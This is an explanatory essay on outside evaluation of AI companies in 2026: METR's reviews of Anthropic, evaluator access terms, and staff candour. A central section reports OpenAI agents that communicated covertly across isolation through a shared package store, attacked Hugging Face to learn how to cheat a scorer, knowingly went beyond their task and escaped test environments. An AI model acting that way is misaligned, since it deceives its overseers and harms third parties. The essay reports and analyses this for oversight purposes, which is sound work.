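Two earlier reviews show that extra access can support a company's account or undermine it. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on an unredacted report about the model Claude Opus 4.6 and found its evidence "generally clearly represented". In May, METR (2026) published a review of another report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the same model automating research. With additional non-public material from Anthropic, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

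### Conclusions without the evidence

METR had much deeper access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR interviewed staff and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI explained much of the increase.

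Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read the same data differently, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Scripps News reports that METR's own staff disagreed on some points.

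Anthropic argues that the redacted details would help other companies speed up too. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, conceded in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would increase the risks METR worries about. He also described the information as commercially sensitive. The safety argument is reasonable, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and had financial reasons to keep the same facts secret. A regulator with the unredacted version could judge whether each redaction was necessary.

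On the same day METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation at OpenAI followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, rather than a company's report. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour.

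Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the breach, and criticise its terms. The investigators had six days, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

Even under these terms, Wijk and colleagues could report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

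The hacking test's creators estimated that 30–40% of its tasks were impossible to complete as intended. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task, but they joined it because they thought it would help the other agents.

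The researchers nearly had to base their conclusions on much poorer records. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied another 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. It chose these with a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board.

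The researchers then tested whether the larger set was complete, much as an accountant would, but with the message board in place of the customer orders. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They estimated that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity and captured slightly more than 90% of the activity itself.

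But OpenAI also supplied the copy of the message board, which it made after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the messages. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had significantly altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers had AI agents read most of them. OpenAI, which had supplied the transcripts, also provided about $400,000 of free credits for the agents. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

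The agreed scope excluded some of the questions that a regulator would probably ask first:

- Did OpenAI's safeguards work?
- How far did the intrusion reach?
- Was the company's own investigation sound, and would its planned fixes help?
- What happened after 13 July, when agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own infrastructure?

For answers to these questions, the public depends mostly on OpenAI. Its technical report revealed that the company learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. These admissions are fairly credible because they embarrass the company. But the outside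 researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their job, so they could not say whether it left out anything worse.

METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes a separate three-week test in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

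### Evaluators who stay

Short visits limit what evaluators can learn, and one solution is to give them continuing access. Dario Amodei proposed this in a September essay, offering a team of outsiders "employee-like" access to Anthropic. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also said he would welcome outside evaluators.

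The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, replied with an open letter on 18 September. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among those who signed. Jefferson Public Radio later put the number of signatories above 200. According to the two outlets, the letter asked for:

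- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors
- access to the board
- full editorial control and freedom to publish
- protection from retaliation
- disclosure and reduction of conflicts of interest
- several evaluation groups at each company, with different specialities

The hardest point to settle was what reviewers could publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over this, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 14 October METR proposed terms that included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

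The next day Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work inside the company. The team has six people, with office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, CNA reports. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
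| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may object publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR was the only evaluator in the third tier when the arrangement began. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

These terms meet the letter's demand on publication fairly well. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and may redact only narrow categories of information, whereas it could have vetoed the October review entirely. But the letter called for several groups to have the same access as the company's safety staff, and so far only one group comes close.

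It's also unclear how much METR can see. CNA reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits, but UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists these as things Anthropic may remove from METR's reports. This matters because an evaluator who has studied a model's architecture can use that knowledge in a conclusion without publishing the details. If METR can't see customer data, it will find it harder to check how Claude behaves with the public.

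OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge leaves each company to choose whom it works with and on what terms.

### How independent are they?

Amodei compared the plan to banking, where regulators station supervisors inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only the authority that Anthropic grants and can take away.

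Anthropic could end METR's access, and METR has no legal power to stop it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Laws that let officials inspect companies solve this problem, although the EU's powers over general-purpose models don't include entering a provider's premises.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the rules for financial auditors. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, which removes one conflict of interest, but it does take free computing credits and needs companies to keep inviting it.

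Wijk and colleagues acknowledge this pressure. They write that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this worry affected their judgement calls while they drafted the report and negotiated redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but a reader can't tell which sentences would have been harsher without it.

METR has published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, so Gyges goes too far in treating the arrangement as worthless. But depending on a single group would be risky. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators, who have deep access, with a larger body of auditors who have less access but more independence. Using both seems sensible. In the Goyal team's experiments on fairness, extra queries and computing power helped auditors more than deeper access did, so auditors with less access could still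 do useful work on such questions.

### Can staff speak freely?

Even an evaluator working inside a company needs employees to explain where to look. At OpenAI, the outside researchers could not search the company's infrastructure. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put together the datasets it gave them. If employees are afraid to volunteer information, an evaluator may never learn which dataset to request.

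On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

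The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that the job was to talk to METR, and that the company objected to how Korbak did so. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

An outsider can't tell which account is right without seeing the communications and the policies. A company may have good reason to dismiss an employee who mishandles secrets, even by sharing them with an approved evaluator. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees may conclude that talking to METR is dangerous, and evaluators could learn less as a result.

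Some employees speak only after leaving, when they can talk more freely but can no longer show an evaluator the company's files. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major releases and resigned in the same week as the dismissals. Robinson said that the companies building AI aren't being nearly careful enough.

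Clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would help, as would the private interviews METR proposed. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This is more useful than only permitting interviews, because staff can mention problems the evaluators hadn't thought to ask about.

### Protecting secrets during a visit

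Companies reasonably worry that visitors will leak what they see. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. This limits the damage one careless or dishonest employee could do, but fewer colleagues can check the work.

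OpenAI used several other protections during the Hugging Face investigation. The researchers worked on its premises and gave it a private report with more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish at most 30 word for word, so they paraphrased some of the others. The message board was part of a store of about 20 million files and directories. The researchers worked directly with only the 1.2 million entries that looked like messages, and examined the rest with an OpenAI employee. This let them check that OpenAI hadn't left out a large body of messages, without giving them the whole store.

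Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them could prepare. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a method for testing a Google model without letting Google see the evaluator's prompts. The partners published the method but no score for the model. In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined ran an earlier demonstration with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The secure calculation took just over a minute, but it used GPT-2 in place of a frontier model and five rows of a dataset in place of a confidential biosecurity test. The demonstration suggests that the approach can work, but gives little evidence of its cost or reliability at full scale. The approach suits a fixed list of questions better than an investigation, where each answer determines what to ask next.

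### How quickly findings age

Inspection takes time, and companies keep changing their models while it goes on. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March, but METR didn't publish it until May. METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report covered the models as they were on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as a year ago, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would have made in about seven months at the old pace.

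An account of what OpenAI's agents did in July will stay true unless new evidence contradicts it, while a conclusion that risk is low because the models can't do much may be out of date after the next release. Evaluators who work inside a company could notice such a change within days, but the public will benefit only if the evaluators can also publish quickly.
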